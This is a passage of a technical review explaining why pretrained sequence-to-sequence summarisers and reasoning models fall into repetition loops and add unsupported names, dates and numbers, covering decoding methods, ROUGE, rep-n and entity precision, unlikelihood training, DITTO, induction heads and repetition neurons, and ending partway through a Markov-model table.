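# Repetition and hallucinated entities in abstractive summaries from pretrained sequence-to-sequence models: causes and mitigations

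## How pretrained summarisers work, and how the two failures are measured

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to produce a short version of a longer text. Extractive systems copy sentences from the text, while abstractive systems write a summary in new words. Three models from 2019 and 2020 set a pattern for abstractive work: BART, from Facebook AI, and T5 and PEGASUS, both largely from Google. Each is a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network in which an encoder reads the source and a decoder writes the output piece by piece. Researchers first trained each model on a huge collection of ordinary text (pretraining), then on pairs of documents and human-written summaries (fine-tuning).

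Pretrained summarisers usually write fluently, but they fail in two well-known ways. They can get stuck repeating the same phrase, or they can state a name, date, place or number that the source does not support. To follow the arguments about the causes, a reader needs to know how these models produce text and what researchers count as repetition or invention. The measurements in this section date from 2017 to 2022 and describe models of that period.

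### One article through the network

Take a made-up news article:

> The appeal court in Leeds met on Tuesday. Judge Okafor heard the case of 212 workers who lost their jobs when a paper mill closed. Two lawyers spoke for the workers and one for the mill's Dutch owners.

A journalist might summarise this as "Judge Okafor heard the mill workers' appeal in Leeds on Tuesday". Researchers call a human-written summary like this the reference summary when a dataset pairs it with its article.

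Software first splits the article into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through the encoder, a stack of layers (twelve in the large version of BART). The main operation in each layer is self-attention. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), which introduced T5, describes self-attention as replacing each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the others. Training determines how the network computes the weights. After a few layers, the vector for the word "met" can contain information about which court met, where and when.

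The decoder generates the summary from left to right. Its layers apply self-attention to the tokens written so far, then cross-attention, which takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors. The decoder's output layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in T5. Each new token therefore depends on both the article and the summary so far, and the architecture doesn't fix how much each one counts.

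The probability of a whole summary $y$ given a source $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the decoder gives the four tokens of "The court met ." probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the whole summary has probability 0.036.

Training works on the same quantity. The loss for one article and its reference summary is

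$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

which comes to 3.32 in the example, using natural logarithms. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to bring the loss down over the whole dataset. During training the decoder always receives the reference's own words as its prefix, even where it would have put something else (the term for this is teacher forcing). When it writes a real summary it has only its own words to continue from.

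This loss does not measure whether a summary is true or supported by the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that maximising the likelihood of the reference word by word does not necessarily reward a model for sticking to its source. If a model predicts "Thursday" where the reference has "Tuesday", the error increases one term of the sum, just as a poor choice of verb would. When the reference contains something that the article lacks, learning to produce it lowers the loss.

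### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Summaries are scarcer than ordinary text, so all three models are first trained to repair deliberately damaged text, which requires no summaries. The models differ in how the text is damaged.

To pretrain BART, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) removed spans of text averaging three tokens and replaced each with a single mask token, which hid the span's length. They also shuffled the sentences. The decoder then had to write out the full original document. The training text was 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages.

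T5 has a smaller task, which is to predict only the missing tokens after 15% are dropped from the input. For example, if "for inviting" and "last" are dropped from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the encoder receives "Thank you [X] me to your party [Y] week". The target output is "[X] for inviting [Y] last [Z]", where [Z] marks the end.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *PEGASUS*, used a pretraining task closer to summarising. They estimated each sentence's importance by how many words it shared with the rest of the document, removed the highest-scoring sentences, and trained the decoder to write them from what remained. In the large model, they left a fifth of the chosen sentences in the input to encourage copying. They trained one version of the model on 350 million web pages and another on 1.5 billion news-like articles.

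All three tasks reward a plausible guess at text that the input lacks. A summary ought to contain very few such guesses.

Fine-tuning continues with the same loss on pairs of articles and reference summaries. Some models have more to learn at this stage than others. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model that has only filled gaps has never written natural text, since every one of its pretraining targets begins with a marker. BART's decoder has already written whole documents. Both models learn the length and style of a summary from fine-tuning, as well as what summaries in the particular dataset tend to mention. If the journalists who wrote them usually give full names and ages, the model learns to do the same.

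### Turning probabilities into words

The network only supplies probabilities. A separate procedure, decoding, picks the tokens, and the same network can write quite different summaries under different procedures.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss a sentence that is more probable overall. Suppose "The" has probability 0.5 as the first word and "Judge" has 0.4, but no word has more than 0.3 after "The", while "Okafor" has 0.9 after "Judge". Greedy decoding starts with "The", so its first two words have a combined probability of at most 0.15. Beam search keeps several partial outputs at each step, and with a beam of two it would find "Judge Okafor", which has probability 0.36. Beam search is still an approximation, because there are too many possible summaries to search them all.

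Raffel and colleagues used greedy decoding for their baseline T5 experiments. Lewis and colleagues used beam search with a beam of five for BART, and Zhang and colleagues used beam search for the large PEGASUS model. Both added a length penalty to offset beam search's bias towards short outputs, which arises because each extra token multiplies the output's probability by a number below one. Lewis and colleagues also removed duplicate trigrams (runs of three tokens) during the search, so one cannot tell from BART's published scores how often the model would loop without that rule. Zhang and colleagues reported, as a qualitative observation, that PEGASUS rarely repeated itself and needed no countermeasure.

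Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. To keep out very unlikely tokens, top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable ones, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.95. Random draws break up loops. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, consider sampling less relevant to tightly constrained tasks such as translation, where researchers prefer beam search. News summarisation is partly constrained in the same way. If the event happened on another day but the model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.2, sampling will put the wrong day in about one summary out of five.

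### CNN/DailyMail, XSum and ROUGE

Two news datasets dominate this literature. CNN/DailyMail pairs about 311,000 articles from the two outlets with the bullet points their editors wrote. *Get To The Point* (2017) reports an average of 781 tokens per article and 56 tokens per summary, in three or four sentences. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each article opens with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author. XSum uses that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. This avoided the need to write new summaries, but it removed the first sentence from the source, and a news story often gives names in full there.

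The usual score on both datasets is ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Papers mostly report F1 multiplied by 100. F1 balances the share of the summary's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the summary.

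Narayan and colleagues compared the datasets, with CNN and the Daily Mail taken separately:

| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article, words | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average reference summary, words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Word pairs in the reference that are absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| Four-word runs in the reference that are absent from the article | 80% | 80% | 98% |
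| ROUGE-2 from copying the article's opening | 11.1 | 18.4 | 1.6 |

More than half the word pairs in CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries do not appear in the article, as the table shows, so the dataset's frequent description as extractive needs some care. The description does fit in that copying alone earns most of BART's score. In the comparison that Lewis and colleagues published, the first three sentences of the article scored 17.6 in ROUGE-2 on CNN/DailyMail and BART scored 21.3. On XSum, the opening sentence scored 1.6 and BART scored 22.3.

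Pretraining and fine-tuning both raised these scores. Raffel and colleagues' baseline T5 reached a ROUGE-2 of 19.24 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 17.60 for the same network without pretraining. On the same dataset, PEGASUS scored 13.28 before any fine-tuning, 19.35 after fine-tuning on a thousand examples and 21.47 after fine-tuning on the full training set.

ROUGE is much less useful for detecting invented facts. For the court article, the output "Judge Grace Okafor heard the mill workers' appeal in Leeds on Thursday" has the wrong day and a first name that appears nowhere in the article, yet it shares ten words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 of 87. A careful paraphrase, "On Tuesday staff from a closed paper factory took their case to a Leeds courtroom", shares three words with the reference and scores 23. The same problem occurs with real outputs. Maynez and colleagues print an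 XSum article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary described him as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and said he had been elected. It got a ROUGE-1 of 45.7, well above the system's average of 30.0 on the articles they sampled.

ROUGE detects repetition only partly. A repeated sentence adds words without adding matches, so it lowers the F1 score, and the effect is visible where loops are common. *Get To The Point* added a coverage mechanism, which tracks the parts of the source already summarised to prevent repeats, and ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose from 36.4 to 39.5. On XSum, where a summary is a single sentence with little room to loop, the same mechanism lowered the score from 29.7 to 28.1. But ROUGE penalises a repeated sentence no more than any other surplus sentence of the same length. If one summary in a hundred loops and loses ten points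 for it, the dataset average falls by a tenth of a point, which is easy to mistake for noise. ROUGE also cannot detect a stock phrase that recurs across summaries, because it compares one summary with one reference at a time.

### Counting repetition

The standard measure of repetition within one output is rep-n, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens:

$$\text{rep-}n = 1-\frac{\text{number of unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}$$

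Suppose a summariser writes "The court met ." three times. Counting the full stops, the output has 12 tokens and 11 bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). Only four of the bigrams are distinct: "The court", "court met", "met ." and ". The". So rep-2 is 1 − 4/11, or about 0.64. The sentence written once would score 0, and written 25 times it would score 0.96. Comparing rep-n between models that write at different lengths is risky because the score depends on how long the loop runs, which is often determined by the length limit.

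Human text also scores above zero, since a report that mentions Judge Okafor twice contains a duplicate bigram. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022) reports a rep-2 of 0.039 for human-written Wikipedia passages. When GPT-2, a decoder-only language model, continued the openings of such passages, its rep-2 was 0.69 with greedy decoding, 0.72 with beam search and 0.045 with nucleus sampling. Welleck and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2019 with another language model, where 43% of n-grams were repeats under greedy decoding, compared with 0.5% in human text.

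These results are for open-ended generation, in which a model continues a passage and has no source to stay close to, so they may not hold for summaries. The sensible baseline for a summariser is the rep-n of the reference summaries in its own dataset, because having no repeats at all can also be a fault. Welleck and colleagues object to blocking repeated n-grams because it also removes repeats that would occur naturally.

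Self-repetition is a different matter, and rep-n does not register it. Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, define it as the recurrence of an n-gram of four or more words in a system's summaries of different sources. Their score for a dataset is the share of summaries that contain at least one such n-gram. For a single summary $i$ with $m$ of these n-grams they use

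$$R_i=\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m}N_k+1\Big)$$

where $N_k$ is the number of summaries that contain the $k$-th one. A summary that uses a stock phrase once can have a rep-n of 0 and a high $R_i$.

The human baseline on this measure is very high because journalists and scientists reuse stock phrases. Salkar and colleagues found that 69% of the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail share a run of four or more words with another reference, as do 60% in XSum, 27% in a set of Reddit posts and 99% in a set of scientific papers. The summarisers they tested exceeded the human rate on news, but on scientific papers the human rate is too close to 100% for the measure to distinguish machine summaries from human ones. Datasets of different sizes are not fully comparable even after dividing by the number of summaries, because each summary added to a collection creates another chance of a match.

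### Counting invented entities

A hallucination is content in a summary that the source does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article dates it to 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a claim that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article does not mention China.

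Papers do not all define intrinsic and extrinsic errors the same way, so their counts of the two types are not always comparable. Maynez and colleagues, who drew the distinction earlier for summarisation, reserve "intrinsic" for errors that recombine material from the document, such as describing a candidate as a former mayor. Under that definition, a wrong year that appears nowhere in the article would be extrinsic.

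A second distinction cuts across this one. A statement is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, give an example from BART. The article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". That is correct, and the article supports neither the title nor the first name. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities in 800 of BART's XSum summaries:

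| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false, or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

In Cao and colleagues' evaluation, about half of the entities that BART added from outside the article were true. A year earlier, Maynez and colleagues had reported that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but they tested older systems and judged hallucinated spans of every kind, not only entities.

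Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they improve the summary, and Cao and colleagues argue that they can give the reader useful background. Ji and colleagues observe that most of the literature still treats them with caution, because nobody can check them against the source. That caution seems right when a reader relies on the summary instead of the document, as with a medical record, but less so when the summary adds a well-known politician's first name.

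Names and numbers get most of the attention because the mistakes cluster there. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that summarisers' errors most often involve entity names, numbers and pronouns. Entities are also easy to check by machine. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, proposed the measure that this literature needs most often, entity precision:

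$$\text{entity precision}=\frac{\text{entities in the summary that match the source}}{\text{all entities in the summary}}$$

An off-the-shelf program finds the entities. A name of several words counts as a match if any of its words, other than ones like "the", occurs in the source, so "Barack Obama" matches an article that has only "Obama".

The earlier example summary, "Judge Grace Okafor heard the mill workers' appeal in Leeds on Thursday", has three entities. "Leeds" matches the article and "Thursday" does not. "Grace Okafor" matches through the surname, although the article doesn't support "Grace", even if that is the judge's real first name. Entity precision is 2/3, or 0.67. If the rule required the whole name to match, it would be 1/3. If the count left out dates, it would be 2/2, even though the summary gives the wrong day. Nan and colleagues ignored dates, times and numerals when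 they used entity matching to clean training data, because the same date or number can be written in many ways.

String matching can also penalise faithful summaries. "Judge Okafor heard three lawyers in Leeds" is faithful, since two lawyers plus one make three, but the word "three" is not in the article, so the summary scores 0.67, the same as the one with the wrong day. Similarly, "the Netherlands" would not match "Dutch", and "more than 200" would not match "212". Conversely, if the article had also mentioned a ruling due on Thursday, the false "Thursday" would have matched and raised the score to 1. Nan and colleagues recognised this last problem, in which the entities are in the source but the relation between them is wrong, and left it for later work.

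It is not well established how much these misjudgements matter in practice. Nan and colleagues checked ten XSum reference summaries by hand and found every entity and every match correct, but the sample was very small and included only human-written summaries. Cao and colleagues offer a better test. On their labelled entities, a simple check for word overlap with the article separated supported from unsupported entities with 92.9% accuracy. Its accuracy at separating true from false entities was 81.3%, as one would expect of a method that consults only the article. However, they had first removed the 55 misused entities, which a string match is bound to pass. These were only 2% of the total, so including them would hardly have changed the result for BART on XSum. For a model whose errors are mostly misused entities from the article, excluding them could make the check look far more accurate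 than it is.

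## The view that loops come from decoding and self-reinforcement

One explanation attributes repetition loops partly to decoding, the procedure that picks the words. Greedy decoding and beam search look for highly probable text, and language models often assign repetitive text a very high probability. Each repeat then makes another more likely, an effect called self-reinforcement. On this view, a decoder that picks the most likely token and a model that copies from its own output are enough to cause a loop.

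Most of the evidence comes from open-ended generation, so the loop rates need not carry over to summaries, though the mechanism might.

### Probable text and human text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted an output as looping if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, the inverse of the average probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means a typical token had a probability of about one in twelve.

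| Source of the text | Share ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, beam of 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from the whole vocabulary | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |

All four machine rows use the same network. Changing only the decoding reduced the loop rate from 74% to under 1%, which is the best single argument for this view.

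GPT-2 assigns far more probability per token to its own loops than to human writing. Beam search is approximate, but it is therefore unlikely to loop because it misses better and more probable text, and a more thorough search would not lead towards human writing. In one example, widening the beam to 64 made the model stop without writing anything. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is improbable by nature, because people try not to state the obvious, and conclude that larger models with the same word-by-word training are unlikely to solve the problem.

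Sampling from the whole vocabulary avoids loops but produces incoherent text, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together hold much of the probability. Nucleus sampling excludes these tokens. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that dropping every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has nonzero probability in the true distribution. This explains why truncated sampling produces coherent text. It avoids loops because it still picks tokens at random.

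### What one repetition does to the next

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that the probability of a phrase rose each time it recurred. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this systematically. They trained a decoder-only model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. Then they took a sentence, pasted it into the context up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For each copy they calculated three numbers:

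- The average token probability is the mean over all the tokens in the copy.
- The rate of increase is the share of tokens with a higher probability than in the original sentence.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that have both gained probability and become the model's top choice.

The tokens in the earlier example, "The court met .", might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 at the first occurrence and 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.85 at the second. The average rises from 0.50 to 0.61, and three of the four probabilities increase, so the rate of increase is 0.75. If another word has a probability of 0.4 where "court" has 0.3, only "The" and "met" are winners. The full stop is still the top choice, but it does not count because its probability fell. The winner rate is therefore 0.5.

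Xu and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In all three sets, a single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. With further copies, all three measures rose almost steadily and then levelled off. The random strings are the most telling case because nothing in the training text could have made them likely, so their rising probability had to come from the context.

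When a sentence had a high initial probability, repetition raised that probability faster, and it neared its ceiling after only a few copies. Greedy decoding produces sentences that already have a high probability under the model. The model's tendency to copy then makes a repeat more probable, and each repeat raises the probability of the next.

The experiment explains less about how a loop starts, because each probability is measured with the earlier words of the copy already in place. A high probability for "oranges" after "I love oranges . I love" shows that the model would probably finish the repeat, but not what would lead it to write "I love" again.

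### How long a loop lasts

Suppose a model has just finished a phrase and will go through it again with probability $q$, the same each time. Under sampling, the chance of at least one more repeat is $q$, the chance of at least two is $q^2$, and so on. The expected number of further repeats is

$$q+q^2+q^3+\dots=\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This is 1 when $q$ is 0.5 and 99 when $q$ is 0.99.

For a phrase of several tokens, $q$ is the product of their probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a $q$ of 0.35, so a sampled loop would continue for only about half a repeat on average. Greedy decoding would never leave the same loop, because the repeated token is always the most probable. The same would be true at 0.4 per token, provided that no alternative had a higher probability. For greedy decoding, the winner rate therefore matters more than the probability itself.

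Self-reinforcement can trap sampling in a loop too. Once each of the ten tokens has probability 0.999, the probability $q$ of repeating the whole loop is about 0.99, and the loop runs for about 99 more rounds on average. Nucleus sampling does even worse at that point. With a threshold of 0.95, it excludes every alternative to a token whose probability is above 0.95, so it becomes greedy decoding. Sampling helps mostly by breaking up a repeat before it has gained much probability.

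A fine-tuned summariser can avoid a loop by ending the summary, a possibility these experiments hardly test. Its reference summaries end after a few sentences, so after every full stop the model can produce the end marker instead of the first word of a repeat. Holtzman and colleagues expected less repetition in summarisation for a different reason, which is that the source narrows down what the output can be.

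### The charge against the likelihood loss

Welleck and colleagues instead blame the loss used to train the model. This loss adjusts the whole probability distribution without giving special weight to which token ranks first, although greedy decoding depends only on that. It also scores one token at a time after a human-written prefix, so it doesn't penalize errors that build up as the model continues its own output. In their test, the model's top choice for the next word had already occurred in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word.

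That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfectly accurate model could show it. If some earlier word had a 60% chance of coming next at every position, the model's top prediction would always be a repeat, but human text would repeat only 60% of the time.

Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss. At position $t$ it takes a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens, which are all the earlier tokens in the context except the correct next one, and uses

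$$L_t=-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 1, an unwanted token with probability 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 2.3. A sequence-level version lets the model continue a passage by greedy decoding and then penalises each token that belongs to a repeated n-gram. This addresses the mismatch with human-written prefixes, since the model now trains on its own output.

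Welleck and colleagues trained with the token-level penalty, then made 1,500 updates that mixed in the sequence-level one. On Wikitext-103, the combination cut duplicate 4-grams from 44.2% to 5.8% under greedy decoding and from 52.3% to 1.3% under beam search. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model's beam-search output to the baseline's in 82% of comparisons. Training can therefore remove loops without any change to the decoder, but this doesn't establish that the likelihood loss caused them, because a penalty aimed at repeats should reduce repeats whatever causes them.

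Xu and colleagues aimed their own method, DITTO, at self-reinforcement itself. They repeat a random training sentence until it fills the context and mix such examples equally with ordinary training. If a token has probability $p_n$ in the $n$-th repeat and had $p_{n-1}$ in the copy before, its loss is

$$L=-\log\big(1-|p_n-\lambda p_{n-1}|\big)$$

The optimiser treats $p_{n-1}$ as a constant. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the loss is zero if a token with probability 0.8 in one copy has probability 0.4 in the next, and 0.51 if it stays at 0.8. The model therefore learns to make each further repeat less likely than the last.

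Their comparison on Wikitext-103, all with greedy decoding, includes MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a body of machine text resembles human text:

| Training | Duplicate 4-grams | Duplicate sentences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, token and sequence level | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 0.77 |
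| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

DITTO produced the most human-like text, while the combined unlikelihood penalties removed more repetition but often led to continuations that had little to do with the opening. When Xu and colleagues repeated their copying test on the newly trained models, the probability of a repeated sentence fell quickly as copies accumulated in the model trained with DITTO, but still rose in the one trained with unlikelihood.

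These results count somewhat against the view that self-reinforcement is the main cause of repetition. Unlikelihood training removed most loops without removing the self-reinforcing effect, presumably because the model rarely started a loop. DITTO reversed the effect for whole sentences, yet its output had twenty times as many duplicate 4-grams as human text. Self-reinforcement explains well why a loop persists, but much repetition evidently has another cause.

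Xu and colleagues also tried DITTO on summaries. They fine-tuned BART on CNN/DailyMail with pseudo-examples that repeat one sentence of the reference summary up to the length limit. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.11 to 44.41. But they kept BART's usual trigram blocking, which prevents any trigram from appearing twice, so neither model could have repeated a whole sentence of three or more tokens. The gain of 0.3 points must therefore have another cause, perhaps a slightly better choice of content. They also reported no repetition rate for the summaries, so the experiment shows almost nothing about loops in summarisation. A milder penalty worked best there ($\lambda$ of 0.9 instead of 0.5), and they suggest that repetition is less severe when the task leaves less freedom.

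### Copying circuits

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism inside the network that could produce the self-reinforcement seen in its outputs. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, each calculating its own weighted average. An induction head is an attention head that completes patterns of the form [A][B] … [A] with another [B].

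In the context "The court met . The court", a head in an earlier layer adds some information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "met" contains a trace of "court". The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current token "court" against these traces, attends to "met", and raises that word's probability. This works for any pair of tokens, which fits the finding that even random strings reinforce themselves.

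Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers and found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, at the same moment the models become much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is correlational.

The feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately between the attention layers, also contribute to loops. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four language models and compared the average activation of each neuron in these layers over the 30 tokens before the loop began and the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, mostly in the last layer and around the middle of the network. Switching them off from the start of the loop removed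 up to 25% of loops, or 35% with the best settings. Forcing them on in normal text produced new loops. Typically, the model finished its current sentence and then copied text from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to promote copying in general.

About 70% of the loops remained, and Hiraoka and Inui do not settle what caused them. Forcing randomly chosen neurons to activate also produced many loops, though fewer. A network in an abnormal state may start repeating itself even without a circuit dedicated to repetition.

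The copying machinery is also hard to remove because models use it to learn from examples in the prompt. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B ten worked examples of a simple pattern, such as XHXH, and asked it to classify new strings. Switching off three or more of the model's 1,024 attention heads, starting with the strongest induction heads, cut its recognition of letter patterns by about 75%. Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers cut it by up to 60%. Switching off those in the middle layers reduced repetition with little harm to pattern recognition, which makes them a better target.

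Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, give the clearest evidence that copying is not the only mechanism. They fed 16,000 sentence openings to Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, and greedy decoding ended in a loop in 82% of cases. They also built a second set of prompts in which the text of each loop already appeared twice. Both sets led to the same output, but the network produced it differently. After the doubled text, the model's confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle, and most of the contribution came from a few attention heads. After natural text, confidence was high from the first cycle and many heads each contributed a little. The heads prominent in copying became fully active only after two cycles.

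So a natural loop can begin before the copying circuit takes over. Part of the early confidence may reflect selection, since the natural set contains only prompts that went on to loop. Nucleus sampling was much less effective once the prompt contained several cycles, which supports the arithmetic above. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes copying circuits, which develop late in training, from a mechanism that appears very early, in which attention collapses onto tokens with little information, such as newlines.

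All of these experiments used decoder-only models. A copying circuit could also form in the decoder of BART or T5, but cross-attention to the source might counteract it, and the experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### Looping in reasoning models

Loops became common again with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random sampling is. A temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding.

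Every reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at temperature 0, and raising the temperature made loops much rarer, as the decoding view predicts. But the models differed greatly under identical decoding. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on QwQ-32B's outputs, looped in 30%, whereas QwQ-32B looped in 4%. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly, it would loop no more often than QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops, and they treat self-reinforcement as only a "catalyst" that makes a loop harder to leave.

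They demonstrated one such error with a small Transformer trained on walks through a graph. One junction has five exits, only one of which leads to the goal. The training walks take the right exit with probability 0.7 and go back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot tell the exits apart spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each exit 0.14. Going back to the start is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding goes back every time, even though the training walks usually moved forward. Sampling gets the model out of the loop but does not correct the error. In a version where the training walks sometimes tried wrong exits, the model's walks at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

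In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long divisions and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation (training a student model on a teacher's output). But in their results for the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the loop rate falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, while for the Qwen3 models it stays near 30% at every size. The benefit of size probably depends on the model family and the task, so it remains unclear whether Holtzman and colleagues' doubts about larger models were right.

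Two other results from Duan and colleagues limit what decoding can explain. Loops of digits persisted even at temperature 1. In loops made of sentences, the model repeated the same ideas in different words before it repeated any wording, so verbatim copying cannot have started these loops.

### Why models learn to copy

Copying lowers the training loss, which largely explains why the circuits exist. An article that has mentioned Judge Okafor once is likely to mention her again, so a network that can copy her name predicts the next mention better. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out how the circuit develops in a simplified Transformer and found that the time the circuit takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

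None of this explains why a model copies the same sentence five times. The rate of immediate whole-sentence repetition in Wikitext-103 is only 0.02%, so the training text offers almost no examples to imitate. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut, but acknowledge that they did not investigate the deeper reasons, which might lie in the architecture or in language itself. Other researchers argue that the explanations based on self-reinforcement and the likelihood loss can both be reduced to repetition in the training data.

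Training data alone may not determine whether a model loops. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 pretrained models from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. With Pythia-160M, 43% of the starts ended in a single token repeating forever. With GPT-Neo-125M, a Transformer of similar size from the same laboratory and trained on the same corpus, only 5% did. Something besides corpus and size made these two models differ, though the test is far removed from real generation, and as few as nine tokens of preceding text can change its outcome.

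Pipis and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. In their graph task, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant however long a loop had lasted, so the model looped without self-reinforcement. When they replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only went round in circles, the probability of another round climbed towards 1 as the loop went on.

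## The view that loops are learned from repetition in training text

Some researchers think that models learn to loop from the normal repetition in their training text, and that the likelihood loss and self-reinforcement matter only because of that repetition. Ordinary writing constantly repeats words and phrases, though it rarely repeats a whole sentence immediately. A court report names the judge several times, for example, and "of the" appears in almost every paragraph.

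Most of the evidence again comes from decoder-only models continuing a passage. The one large study of summarisers concerns phrases that recur across different summaries, not loops within a single summary.

### Words that lead back to themselves

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, traced loops to the statistics of neighbouring words. They replaced the neural network with a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. A table of probabilities then describes the whole model. Here is one with three words and an end marker:

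| Current word | Next: the | Next: court | Next: mill | Next: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| court | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| mill | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

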